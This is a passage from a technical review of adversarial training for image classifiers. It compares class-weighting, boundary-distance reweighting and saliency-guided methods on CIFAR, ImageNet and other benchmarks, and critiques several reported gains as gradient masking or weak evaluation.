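FRL makes the weakest classes worse on both networks, while DAFA improves them on one and harms them on the other. WAT raises accuracy on the ten worst classes by less than a point and lowers average accuracy by six points. Zhi and colleagues measured 26% average accuracy for WAT with a ResNet-18, far above the 17.5% here, which suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings on this dataset. Only ABSLD clearly helps on both networks, and even with ABSLD they misclassify more than nine in ten attacked images from the weakest classes.

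The number of images per class is one likely cause. Li and Liu derive a bound on how much worse the worst class can do on new images than in training. One of its terms is

$$3B\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for $n$ training images, $K$ classes, a maximum loss of $B$ and a probability $\delta$ that the bound fails. With $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this term is about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100. Bounds of this kind are usually too loose to predict a deep network's accuracy, but the direction is right, because a class with fewer images gives less reliable guidance.

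CODAT computes class losses from a single batch of 128 images, which contains on average about 13 images per CIFAR-10 class but only one or two per CIFAR-100 class. A typical CIFAR-100 batch has no images from more than a quarter of the classes, and a class that CODAT treats as hard may have only one hard image in the batch.

Summary scores can hide these problems. Li and Liu rate a method by the relative gain in its worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in its average accuracy. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the weight-only version of FRL scores 0.900 on CIFAR-100, nearly three times WAT's score of 0.326 on CIFAR-10. But FRL's worst class only went from one correct image to two, while its average accuracy fell from 24.9% to 22.4%. The "fairness elasticity coefficient" of Zhi and colleagues is the exponential of the same quantity, so it also exaggerates such small gains.

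Results are better on datasets with ten classes. On STL-10, which has larger photographs, CFOL raised worst-class accuracy under PGD-20 from 5.9% to 12.3%, and average accuracy also rose slightly. On Imagenette, it raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.5% to 31.9% and lowered the average by 0.7 points. It also helped a VGG-16 and networks that Pethick and colleagues trained and attacked with a budget of 12/255. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, worst-class accuracy rose from 0% to 2% and the average fell by more than three points.

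### Which classes pay?

Moving a boundary between cats and dogs towards the dogs raises accuracy on cats and should lower it on dogs, but the measurements only partly support this. On CIFAR-10, CFOL raised accuracy on cats and deer to about the level of birds and dogs. WAT also improved both cats and deer, so two similar weak classes can gain together. On Tiny ImageNet, CFOL raised the average accuracy of the 123 weakest classes, but accuracy on the stronger ones fell.

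These figures don't show whether the stronger classes lost images to the favoured class or received too little training. Comparing confusion matrices from before and after the change would show which happened. More dogs labelled "cat" would suggest that the boundary between those classes had shifted, while new errors spread over many classes would suggest too little training. DAFA's result on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, suggests that shifting accuracy between neighbouring classes can leave the average almost unchanged, but the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 with MobileNet-v2 shows that this isn't reliable.

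Equal accuracy across classes is also a poor goal by itself. In Li and Liu's comparison, an older cost-sensitive method by Benz and colleagues had by far the most equal class accuracies, but its average accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.3%, more than eight points below TRADES. Its worst-class accuracy was 29.2%, no better than WAT's.

### A large gain on ImageNet

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, report much bigger numbers on the full ImageNet. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten epochs and added entries to each label to record which transformation had altered the image. They state that this improved adversarial robustness by a relative 53.50% and reduced class imbalance by a relative 5.73%. The error under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 70.32% to 32.70%, and the standard deviation of clean error across classes fell from 17.78 to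 16.76 points. Under attack, the spread between classes barely changed, from 15.77 to 15.33.

The robustness figure is hard to believe. It implies 67.3% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.03, nearly twice the usual limit for ImageNet, yet no network on RobustBench's ImageNet list reaches 60% even at the usual limit. The attack also raises the error only six points above the error on clean images. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, and Amerehi and Healy did not use a gradient-free or adaptive attack, which could have ruled it out. Their standard network had the smallest spread across classes under attack, 4.71 points, because it failed on nearly every image of every class.

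### Per-class scores without attacks

All these comparisons depend on the attack. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, try to avoid that with a score from the network's ordinary outputs. For an image of class $y$ it is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x),\,0\Big\}$$

where $p$ denotes the output probabilities. Under the theory of an earlier method, the GREAT Score, this is a guaranteed lower limit on the L2 perturbation needed to change the decision. If the network gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, the score is 0.63. Shah and colleagues average it within each class, report the lowest class average and the gap between highest and lowest, and add two other measures of inequality.

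They applied it to 22 robust networks from RobustBench. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and cars were the strongest in ten of them. These networks come from many training methods and defend against L2 attacks, so the pattern is not limited to one method or to the L-infinity norm. More robust networks also tended to have larger gaps between classes. That correlation may be partly arithmetic, because doubling every class's score would double the gap without changing the classes' relative scores.

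The guarantee is doubtful for networks as people use them. The probabilities depend on a temperature, which Shah and colleagues choose so that ranking networks by score matches their ranking by clean accuracy as closely as possible. If two classes have logits that differ by 1, the score is 0.58 at a temperature of 1 and 1.25 at a temperature of 0.1, yet the network's decisions, and therefore the distance to its boundary, are the same. Rescaling the outputs could not raise a true lower limit on that distance. The scores are more useful for comparing classes within a network, where a developer can use a consistently low score to identify which class to attack and train harder.

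## Training experiments that move decision boundaries away from vulnerable images

Class weights treat all cat pictures alike, although some are much easier to attack than others. Boundary-based methods instead estimate how close each training image lies to the decision boundary, then use the estimate to decide where or how hard to train on that image. The results depend on how good the estimate is, and even more on what the method does with images that already look safe.

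### Three ways to estimate the distance

Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, a network's logit for "cat" is 1.0 higher than its logit for "dog", and no other class matters. Suppose also that the best attack reduces this gap by 0.2 for every 1/255 of perturbation. Real networks are less regular, but these invented numbers are enough to compare the estimates.

The most direct estimate is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Here it is 5/255, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. Nobody can compute this size exactly for a deep network. A search finds one perturbation that changes the answer, and a smaller one may exist, so the estimate can be too large but not too small.

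Counting PGD steps takes less computation, because adversarial training already runs PGD. With steps of 2/255, the logit gap is 0.6 after one step, 0.2 after two and −0.2 after three, so the count is three. Any distance between 4/255 and 6/255 would give about the same count.

The gap between the class probabilities is the estimate of distance to the decision boundary that takes the least computation. A logit gap of 1.0 gives "cat" a probability of 0.73 and "dog" 0.27, a difference of 0.46. Doubling all the logits would raise the difference to 0.76, but the boundary would still be 5/255 away and PGD would still need three steps. The probability gap therefore measures the network's confidence as well as the distance.

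### MMA: training each image at its own boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use the smallest perturbation. They define an image's margin $d_\theta(x,y)$ as the size of that perturbation, and their Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training tries to enlarge it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\} \;+\; \beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

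The first sum covers correctly classified images and pushes the boundary away from each one until the distance reaches $d_{\max}$, after which the image drops out of the sum. Misclassified images have no margin to enlarge, so they get an ordinary classification loss $J_\theta$.

MMA finds the boundary by running PGD with an initial budget and then searching along the direction PGD found. A perturbation of 8/255 makes the network misclassify the cat. Halving it to 4/255 does not, 6/255 does, and 5/255 lands on the boundary. Training then lowers the loss at that point. Ding and colleagues prove that this increases the margin if the step size is suitable. In practice they also give the loss on clean images a weight of one third, because without it the loss became so flat around each image that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

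Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the cat image by up to 8/255, past its decision boundary at 5/255. An update can lower the loss on the perturbed image while moving the boundary closer to the original. This problem doesn't arise for an image whose margin exceeds the attack budget, because the update then raises a lower bound on the margin.

Measurements on 500 CIFAR-10 training images are consistent with this analysis. After ordinary adversarial training with an L2 budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA. Ordinary adversarial training can also fail when the budget is very large. With an L-infinity budget of 24/255, the network classified only 10.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 58.4% when the budget was raised gradually to that level.

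The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images for several L-infinity budgets. An image counts as robust only if it withstands 320 PGD attacks, most of them transferred from other networks.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% |
| Adversarial training at 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% |
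| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% |

MMA's main advantage is that a badly chosen $d_{\max}$ does little harm, whereas ordinary adversarial training at 16/255 loses 16 points of clean accuracy. At the usual budget of 8/255, the better MMA network scores only 0.7 points higher than adversarial training and 5.7 points lower than TRADES.

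Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, compared MMA with plain adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10 networks. MMA scored 57.12% under PGD-20, one point above plain adversarial training, but under AutoAttack it scored 44.52%, compared with 51.92% for plain training. Ding and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by running SPSA, a gradient-free attack, on only 100 images, and it found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

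DyART, a method from 2023, also tracks how the boundary moves during training and favours the most vulnerable images. The movement follows from the logit gap $\phi$ between the true class and its closest rival, which is zero on the boundary. If an update changes the gap by $\Delta\phi$ at the nearest boundary point, the boundary there moves by roughly

$$\frac{\Delta\phi}{\lVert\nabla_x\phi\rVert_1}$$

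under the L-infinity norm, where a positive value means away from the image. For the cat, the denominator is 0.2 per 1/255, so an update that lowers the gap by 0.1 brings the boundary 0.5/255 closer. The same update may move it away from many other images and so reduce the average loss. A method that tracks these movements can detect the conflict and put the images with the smallest margins first.

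### GAIRAT: weights from PGD steps

Jingfeng Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT), leave the attack unchanged and instead change how much each attacked image counts. They argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example. As training continues, more and more images become safe, and these come to dominate the loss at the expense of the few that are still easy to attack. GAIRAT therefore gives an image the weight

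$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of PGD steps needed to fool the network, $K$ is the maximum number, usually 10, and $\lambda$ shifts the curve. The method then rescales the weights so that they average one. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, all weights stay at 1 during an initial period, when the network's boundary still means little.

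With $\lambda = 0$, the cat that is misclassified after three steps has a weight of 0.98 before rescaling. An image misclassified after five steps has a weight of 0.5, and one still classified correctly after all ten has a weight of 0.00005. GAIRAT therefore gives the cat about 20,000 times the weight of a safe image, which effectively leaves safe images out of training.

In the reported results on a WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT raised median accuracy under PGD-20 over five training runs from 51.96% with plain adversarial training to 57.81% at the best checkpoint, and from 46.73% to 53.76% at the last one. Clean accuracy fell by only about one point. The gains were still 4.3 and 4.2 points under PGD+, a stronger attack that takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points. A warning sign appeared in the paper's appendix, where the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced both GAIRAT and plain adversarial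 training to around 40% accuracy on a ResNet-18. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between that attack and the PGD examples used in training.

### The re-evaluation

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 with the published code. They then made a single change to PGD, multiplying the network's logits by a constant before computing the attack's loss. The scaling only helps find the perturbation and doesn't alter the network's predictions.

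The constants tested ranged from 0.01 to 100. Accuracy was lowest at 1, which is the ordinary attack, for plain training and friendly adversarial training, but at 10 for GAIRAT.

| Training | PGD-20, as reported | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+, as reported | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
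| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Using each network's lower PGD-20 score moves GAIRAT from seven points above plain training to almost three below it. This comparison understates GAIRAT's shortfall, because plain training's 46.73% was measured after robust overfitting.

Hitaj and colleagues explain the misleading first result as a subtle form of gradient masking. The gradient that PGD follows shows how this can happen:

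$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k-\nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The attack pushes the image towards each wrong class $k$ in proportion to that class's probability $p_k$. Suppose the logits are 0.5 for "cat", 0.4 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight classes. "Dog" is the closest wrong class but has only 16% of the probability shared among the wrong classes, so the attack mostly pushes the image towards classes that are further away. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the share of "dog" to 87%, and the attack concentrates on it. GAIRAT probably produces flat outputs like these because it gives safe images almost no weight, so training does little to make the network confident about them. Scaling shrinks the gradients of a network that is already confident, which is why it weakens the attack on the other two.

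More PGD steps don't solve the problem, because they follow the same poor gradient. GAIRAT's developers had pointed out on the public review site that a 200-step attack with very small steps barely lowers the method's accuracy, but Hitaj and colleagues argue that this result gives a false sense of robustness.

In their conclusion, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues concede that GAIRAT does not perform equally well against all attacks, but they do not address this re-test. They add that nobody can expect training against one attack to protect against every other. That argument is weak here, because the scaled attack is still PGD with the same budget, and plain adversarial training, which uses the same PGD examples, is more robust to it.

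Hitaj and colleagues suspected that GAIRAT would do badly against AutoAttack, but they did not run the test. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) later did, in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*. Their GAIRAT networks scored 32.89% on a ResNet-18, compared with 47.92% for plain training, and 42.29% on a WideResNet-34-10, compared with 51.90%.

The GAIRAT paper reports an AutoAttack score of 59.64%, but for a different method, trained with 500,000 additional images. This method uses PGD examples for vulnerable images and Carlini-Wagner examples for safe ones, so every image keeps its full weight. The existing method it builds on scored 59.53%, which is 0.11 points lower.

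### Smoother weights: MAIL and VIR

MAIL, which Feng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the step count with the probability gap on the attacked image. In the notation of Fakorede and colleagues, the weight is

$$w=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big),\qquad \mathrm{PM}=p_y(x')-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x')$$

where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the weight changes and $\beta$ where the change happens. At 8/255 the example cat has a logit gap of −0.6 and a probability gap of −0.29. With illustrative settings of $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = 0$, its weight is 0.95, while an image with a gap of +0.6 gets 0.002. The gap is continuous and doesn't depend on the path PGD took, but MAIL can still reduce the weight of safe images to almost nothing.

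Fakorede and colleagues' own method, Vulnerability-aware Instance Reweighting (VIR), combines two signs of vulnerability and adds a minimum weight:

$$w=\alpha\,e^{-\gamma p_y(x)}\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)+\beta$$

The exponential is large when the network has little confidence in the true class even on the clean image. The divergence, KL, is large when the attack changes the output probabilities a lot. For plain adversarial training, the paper sets $\alpha = 7$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = 0.007$. The cat then gets a weight of about 0.008, nearly all of it from the minimum, $\beta$. An image with the same divergence but a clean probability of only 0.2 would get 0.29, about 34 times as much.

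They tested the methods on CIFAR-10, averaging over four runs:

| Training | WideResNet-34-10: PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | ResNet-18: PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 54.45% | 55.17% | 51.90% | 51.58% | 47.92% |
| GAIRAT | 57.09% | 44.96% | 42.29% | 54.91% | 32.89% |
| MAIL | 58.86% | 51.26% | 47.10% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| VIR | 59.82% | 56.11% | 51.94% | 56.42% | 48.21% |
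| TRADES | 54.81% | 56.02% | 53.09% | 52.07% | 48.32% |
| TRADES with VIR | 57.56% | 56.92% | 54.55% | 54.86% | 51.03% |

All three weighting methods beat plain training under PGD-100, but GAIRAT and MAIL do much worse than plain training under AutoAttack. GAIRAT also classified fewer images correctly under the gradient-free Square Attack (51.97%) than under PGD-100 (57.09%), a typical sign of gradient masking. Fakorede and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their GAIRAT result agrees with what Hitaj and colleagues found using a different attack.

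VIR avoids this loss, but its gain over plain training shrinks from about five points under PGD-100 to 0.3 and 0.04 points under AutoAttack. On SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, VIR and plain training differed by at most 0.4 points under AutoAttack. The printed algorithm doesn't rescale the weights to average one, so VIR also makes the training steps much smaller once the weighting starts at epoch 76. An image such as the cat then counts less than a hundredth as much as before. Training a control network with the same small weight for every image would show how much of the PGD gain comes from the smaller steps.

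The combination with TRADES looks better, with AutoAttack gains of 1.5 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.4 on CIFAR-100 and 4.4 on SVHN. But it also puts more weight on stability for every image. The TRADES baseline on the ResNet-18 multiplies its stability term by 4, while VIR-TRADES multiplies it by 5 and then by a weight of at least 1.6, for a total of at least 8. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points, as one would expect from a larger multiple. Without a fairer baseline, such as a TRADES network with a multiple of 8 or higher, it is unclear how much the choice of images contributed.

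### Larger budgets for safe images

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian reverse the usual approach and train harder on the images that look safe. (FRL, the class-level method, does the opposite and enlarges the budgets of weak classes.) Their Margin-Weighted Perturbation Budget (MWPB) sets each image's training budget according to its probability gap $d$ on the clean image:

$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\, e^{\alpha d}$$

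With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and their CIFAR-10 setting of $\alpha = 0.58$, the example cat, whose gap is 0.46, gets a budget of 10.5/255. A very safe image with a gap of 0.95 gets 13.9/255, and a misclassified one with a gap of −0.5 gets 6/255. A second version replaces the gap with a measure of how far all the class probabilities are from the true class's probability, and its budget never falls below 8/255.

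They reason that an attack with a fixed budget raises the loss less on a safe image, because the loss there has a smaller gradient, so the network learns little from it. Their proof assumes that a higher loss always means a larger gradient. That is a strong assumption for a deep network, but the method doesn't depend on the proof.

Training starts with a budget of 4/255 for 80 epochs and then switches to the individual budgets. These are the AutoAttack scores before and after adding MWPB, with a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on the other datasets:

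| Starting method | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L2 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 51.92 → 54.16% | 58.52 → 61.09% | 45.94 → 49.73% | 17.91 → 19.75% |
| TRADES | 53.06 → 54.38% | 58.05 → 60.03% | 46.45 → 50.11% | 16.82 → 18.15% |
| MART | 51.11 → 53.80% | 57.75 → 60.41% | 43.60 → 48.45% | 19.18 → 20.51% |

Every score improves, and the L2 column is evidence that the gains extend beyond the norm used in training. As with class weights, the method adds no module for an attacker to target. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian considered AutoAttack accuracy when choosing $\alpha$, which could inflate the gain, but probably not by much, because with plain training every tested value from 0.5 to 0.85 gave at least 53.6%.

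The short phase with small budgets isn't the main cause either. Without it, MWPB still reached 53.87% under AutoAttack, though clean accuracy fell from 86.85% to 84.39%. The experiments lack a control with a larger budget for all images. MWPB raises the budget of every image that the network classifies correctly, so training with a fixed budget of, say, 11/255 might achieve part of the same gain without adjusting the budget for each image.

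Another general method, adversarial weight perturbation, disturbs the network's weights during training without using distances to the boundary. It scored 53.92%, almost as high as MWPB. Combining the two raised the score to 56.02%, so MWPB adds about two points even to this stronger baseline. The combined score is still two points below the best RobustBench entry trained without additional images.

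Gains at other budgets are less certain. Under PGD-20 with budgets of 6, 10 and 12/255, MWPB was 2.6, 2.5 and 3.5 points more accurate than plain training. But between 8/255 and 12/255, the accuracy of plain training fell only from 56.1% to 45.3%, whereas Ding and colleagues measured a drop from 46.5% to 26.6% for theirs. The networks differ, but Ding and colleagues also used far more attacks per image, so the PGD-20 test may have been too weak at the larger budgets.

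### Do the distant images pay?

Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test images that are classified correctly and for which the attack finds no decision boundary within that distance. The MMA table can therefore be read as a distribution of distances to the boundary. With $d_{\max}$ at 12/255, MMA's clean accuracy is 3.5 points higher than that of ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 3.1 points lower. More images are on the correct side of the boundary, but fewer are far from it. With $d_{\max}$ at 32/255 the pattern reverses, and robust accuracy is 2.9 points lower at 4/255 and 6.6 points higher at 16/255. Both settings reduce accuracy at some perturbation sizes, and the choice of $d_{\max}$ determines which.

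The best evidence on the weighting methods comes from changing VIR's minimum weight. Without a minimum, a ResNet-18 scored 57.20% under PGD-100 and 47.32% under AutoAttack. A minimum of 0.007 lowered the PGD-100 score to 56.42% but raised the AutoAttack score to 48.21%. Setting the weights using only the network's confidence on the clean image gave an AutoAttack score of 45.48%, 2.4 points below plain training. Fakorede and colleagues conclude that GAIRAT and MAIL do badly because they reduce the influence of safe images too much.

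These averages can't show whether the safe images became vulnerable. A researcher could test this by sorting the test images by their distance to the boundary in a plainly trained network, training a second network with the weights, and comparing AutoAttack accuracy within each group. A drop among the most distant images would confirm that favouring the other images had made these more vulnerable. If accuracy also fell among the nearest images, GAIRAT would have failed to protect the images it was designed for.

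## Training experiments guided by saliency maps and visible features

Boundary-based methods select which images need harder training, while some researchers use saliency maps to select which parts of an image need it. A saliency map scores each region of an image by how much it contributes to the network's answer. Researchers used these maps to explain decisions to people before using them in training, so the maps measure importance, and how closely that matches vulnerability is an open question.

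### How a saliency map scores a region

Grad-CAM, the most common method for convolutional networks, works on the channels of the last convolutional layer. If $A_k$ is channel $k$, $Z$ the number of positions in it and $z_c$ the network's score for class $c$, then

$$\alpha_{c,k}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{k,ij}},\qquad L_c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}A_k\Big)$$

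The weight $\alpha_{c,k}$ is the channel's average effect on the score. The map $L_c$ adds up the weighted channels at each position and sets negative totals to zero. For example, if two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.4, a position where their values are 3 and 0 gets 1.5 on the map, while a position where their values are 1 and 2 totals −0.3 and is set to zero. The map is coarse. In the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the last channels are 4-by-4 grids, so each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels.

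LIME needs no access to the network's internals. It hides random parts of the image many times, records the output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which parts were visible. The fit gives more weight to versions that resemble the original image. If hiding a cat's head usually lowers the probability of "cat" by 0.5, the head gets a coefficient of about 0.5.

A training method can use LIME's scores to hide suspect regions, penalise the network's gradients there, or give each pixel its own perturbation budget. The difficulty in all three cases is that LIME removes a region completely, whereas an attacker changes every pixel slightly. A region that matters little when hidden may still have large gradients that an attack can exploit.

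### PART: a smaller budget for unimportant pixels

In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Jiacheng Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first divided CIFAR-10 images into quarters and adversarially trained two ResNet-18 networks, each with a perturbation budget of 6/255 in one quarter and 12/255 in the other three. Moving the smaller budget from the bottom right to the upper left raised clean accuracy from 76.77% to 78% and robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.75% to 47.69%.

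Both networks have the same total budget, so where the perturbation goes seems to matter. But the gain in robustness is less than one point between two individual networks. The test also compares two uneven allocations, so it doesn't show that either is better than an even one.

Their method, Pixel-reweighted Adversarial Training (PART), lets Grad-CAM choose the allocation for each image. Pixels that the map highlights keep the full budget of 8/255 and the rest get 7/255. The first 20 of 80 epochs use ordinary adversarial training, because the map of a barely trained network means little. Jiacheng Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over three runs, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and a WideResNet-34-10 on Tiny ImageNet:

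| Dataset and starting method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 82.58 → 83.42% | 43.69 → 43.65% | 41.63 → 41.74% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 78.16 → 79.36% | 48.28 → 48.90% | 45.05 → 45.97% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 76.82 → 78.67% | 49.86 → 50.26% | 45.10 → 45.19% |
| SVHN, plain adversarial training | 91.06 → 93.14% | 49.83 → 50.34% | 45.48 → 45.67% |
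| Tiny ImageNet, plain adversarial training | 43.51 → 44.87% | 11.70 → 11.93% | 10.53 → 10.76% |

PART mostly improves clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy roughly unchanged. The exception is TRADES on CIFAR-10, where both rise by about a percentage point. The baselines are somewhat low, since other teams measured 44% to 48% under AutoAttack for a plainly trained ResNet-18.

PART adds no module to the finished network, so AutoAttack is a fair test. Jiacheng Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that builds its own Grad-CAM mask and allows perturbations of up to 12/255 on highlighted pixels and 8/255 elsewhere. With 100 PGD steps, plain training scored 36.72% and PART scored 36.84%. Combining PART with TRADES and MART produced gains of 0.5 and 0.4 points.

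The experiments don't include a network trained with a slightly smaller budget everywhere. PART lowers the budget of every pixel outside the highlighted region, and smaller budgets raise clean accuracy by themselves. In Ding and colleagues' test of larger budgets, each reduction of 1/255 added about two points of clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy at 8/255. The effect may be smaller between 8/255 and 7/255, but a uniform cut could plausibly match PART's gain of 0.8 points with plain training.

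A random or inverted mask would test whether the map contributes anything. The inverted mask is especially relevant because the paper's main text keeps the full budget for highlighted pixels, while the algorithm in its appendix reduces the budget for those pixels. Three versions of class activation mapping gave nearly the same results, with AutoAttack scores between 41.74% and 42.03%. This may be because the maps highlight similar pixels, or because the choice of pixels makes no difference.

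The accompanying theory does not help to decide. It considers a linear network with two pixels and a squared loss, and one of its solutions for the second pixel is

$$\delta_2^*=\frac{y-f(x)-\omega_1\varepsilon_1}{\omega_2}\quad\text{when}\quad \delta_1^*=\varepsilon_1$$

With these values, the network outputs exactly $y$, so the perturbation gives zero loss, which is the worst result for an attacker.

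PART also did better than plain training on images with artificial noise, blur and weather. At the mildest level of corruption, its average gain across 19 corruption types was 1.1 points. The version tested had gained 1.2 points on clean images, so it seems to be more accurate in general but no more resistant to corruption.

### The LIME-guided loop

Longwei Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use a saliency map to find features that the network should stop using. They train a ResNet-18 normally, run LIME on it, and call an input feature spurious if any of three things is true:

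- LIME gives it a high score, but a separately trained ResNet-50 does not treat it as relevant.
- The network's output has a large gradient with respect to it.
- Its LIME score varies a lot when the image changes slightly.

They then hide the spurious features, add a penalty on the network's gradients at those features, and train on adversarial examples from FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. After retraining they run LIME again and repeat the cycle. The loss is

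$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{adv}}+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\Big\lVert\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}\Big\rVert^2$$

where $S$ is the set of spurious features and $L_{\text{adv}}$ the loss on the FGSM examples. The second criterion selects features by their gradients and ignores LIME, except that the reference ResNet-50 can again overrule the choice. Part of the loop is therefore closer to ordinary gradient regularisation than its name suggests.

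The reported gains are large:

| Dataset and attack | Baseline | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, budget 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, budget 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, budget 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM, budget 0.01 | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, budget 0.01 | 23.06% | 41.96% |

A budget of 0.01 is again only about a third of the usual limit. The baseline appears to be the normally trained network that the loop starts from. Almost any adversarial training would beat that network, and the loop includes adversarial training. Longwei Wang and colleagues did not compare the loop with FGSM training alone, so these figures don't show how much LIME contributed, if anything. They did not run AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, and they don't state how many steps PGD took.

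Their results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images raise further doubts. Corruption normally lowers accuracy, but under FGSM at 0.01, the refined network averaged 87.15% on the corrupted images and 72.59% on the uncorrupted ones. The baseline was also more accurate on the corrupted images, so the two tests probably used different networks or different attack settings.

On images with artificial fog, at a budget of 0.03, the refined network classified 57.48% correctly under FGSM but only 2.01% under PGD. Training on a single-step attack can teach a network to resist that attack and little else, and that happened here. The failure isn't general, because the network kept more than half of its accuracy under PGD on most other corruptions.

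Longwei Wang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the perturbation needed to change a decision. They divide the gap between two class scores by the size of the network's gradient, after setting the gradient at spurious features to zero on the grounds that training has made it small. But an attacker can still change those pixels, and their small effects add up. For an L-infinity attack, the size of the gradient is the sum of its absolute values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if 1,500 of them each have a gradient of 0.001, they add 1.5 to that sum. Leaving them out makes the calculated limit too high.

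### Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, train the saliency map itself. Their method, EGAT, adds three terms to the ordinary classification loss:

$$L=L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{guide}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{reg}}$$

Like TRADES, the adversarial term penalises changes in the output probabilities between the clean and attacked image, but it also penalises changes in the Grad-CAM map. The guidance term pulls the map towards a guide map that marks the image regions the network should use. The last term uses blends of two images from the same class and favours compact maps.

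Marking objects by hand is expensive, so Chen and colleagues use a greyscale copy of the image as the guide map. They argue that it picks out the edges of objects and patterns of light and dark. But it also gives the highest values to the brightest pixels, whatever they show, so in a photo of a black dog on snow it would direct the network to the snow.

The experiments use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and two photo collections. VLCS has five classes from four older datasets, and Terra Incognita has ten classes of wildlife-camera pictures from four locations. The main attack is PGD with 10 steps and a budget of 0.02, about 5/255 on a 0-to-1 scale. Chen and colleagues tried three further attacks at budgets up to 0.04, but did not try AutoAttack or an attack designed for EGAT.

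The abstract claims that EGAT improves adversarial accuracy by 37%, and a later passage pairs this with a 16% increase in training time. Neither place names the method that EGAT is being compared with. Averaging the published scores narrows it down:

| Training | VLCS, mean of four | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.7% | 13.1% |
| IGN (keeps attributions stable) | 24.1% | 19.7% |
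| IGR (penalises input gradients) | 25.9% | 20.1% |
| DRE (keeps saliency consistent across datasets) | 25.9% | 23.8% |
| EGAT | 62.8% | 56.5% |
| EGAT without the guidance term | 64.0% | 58.1% |

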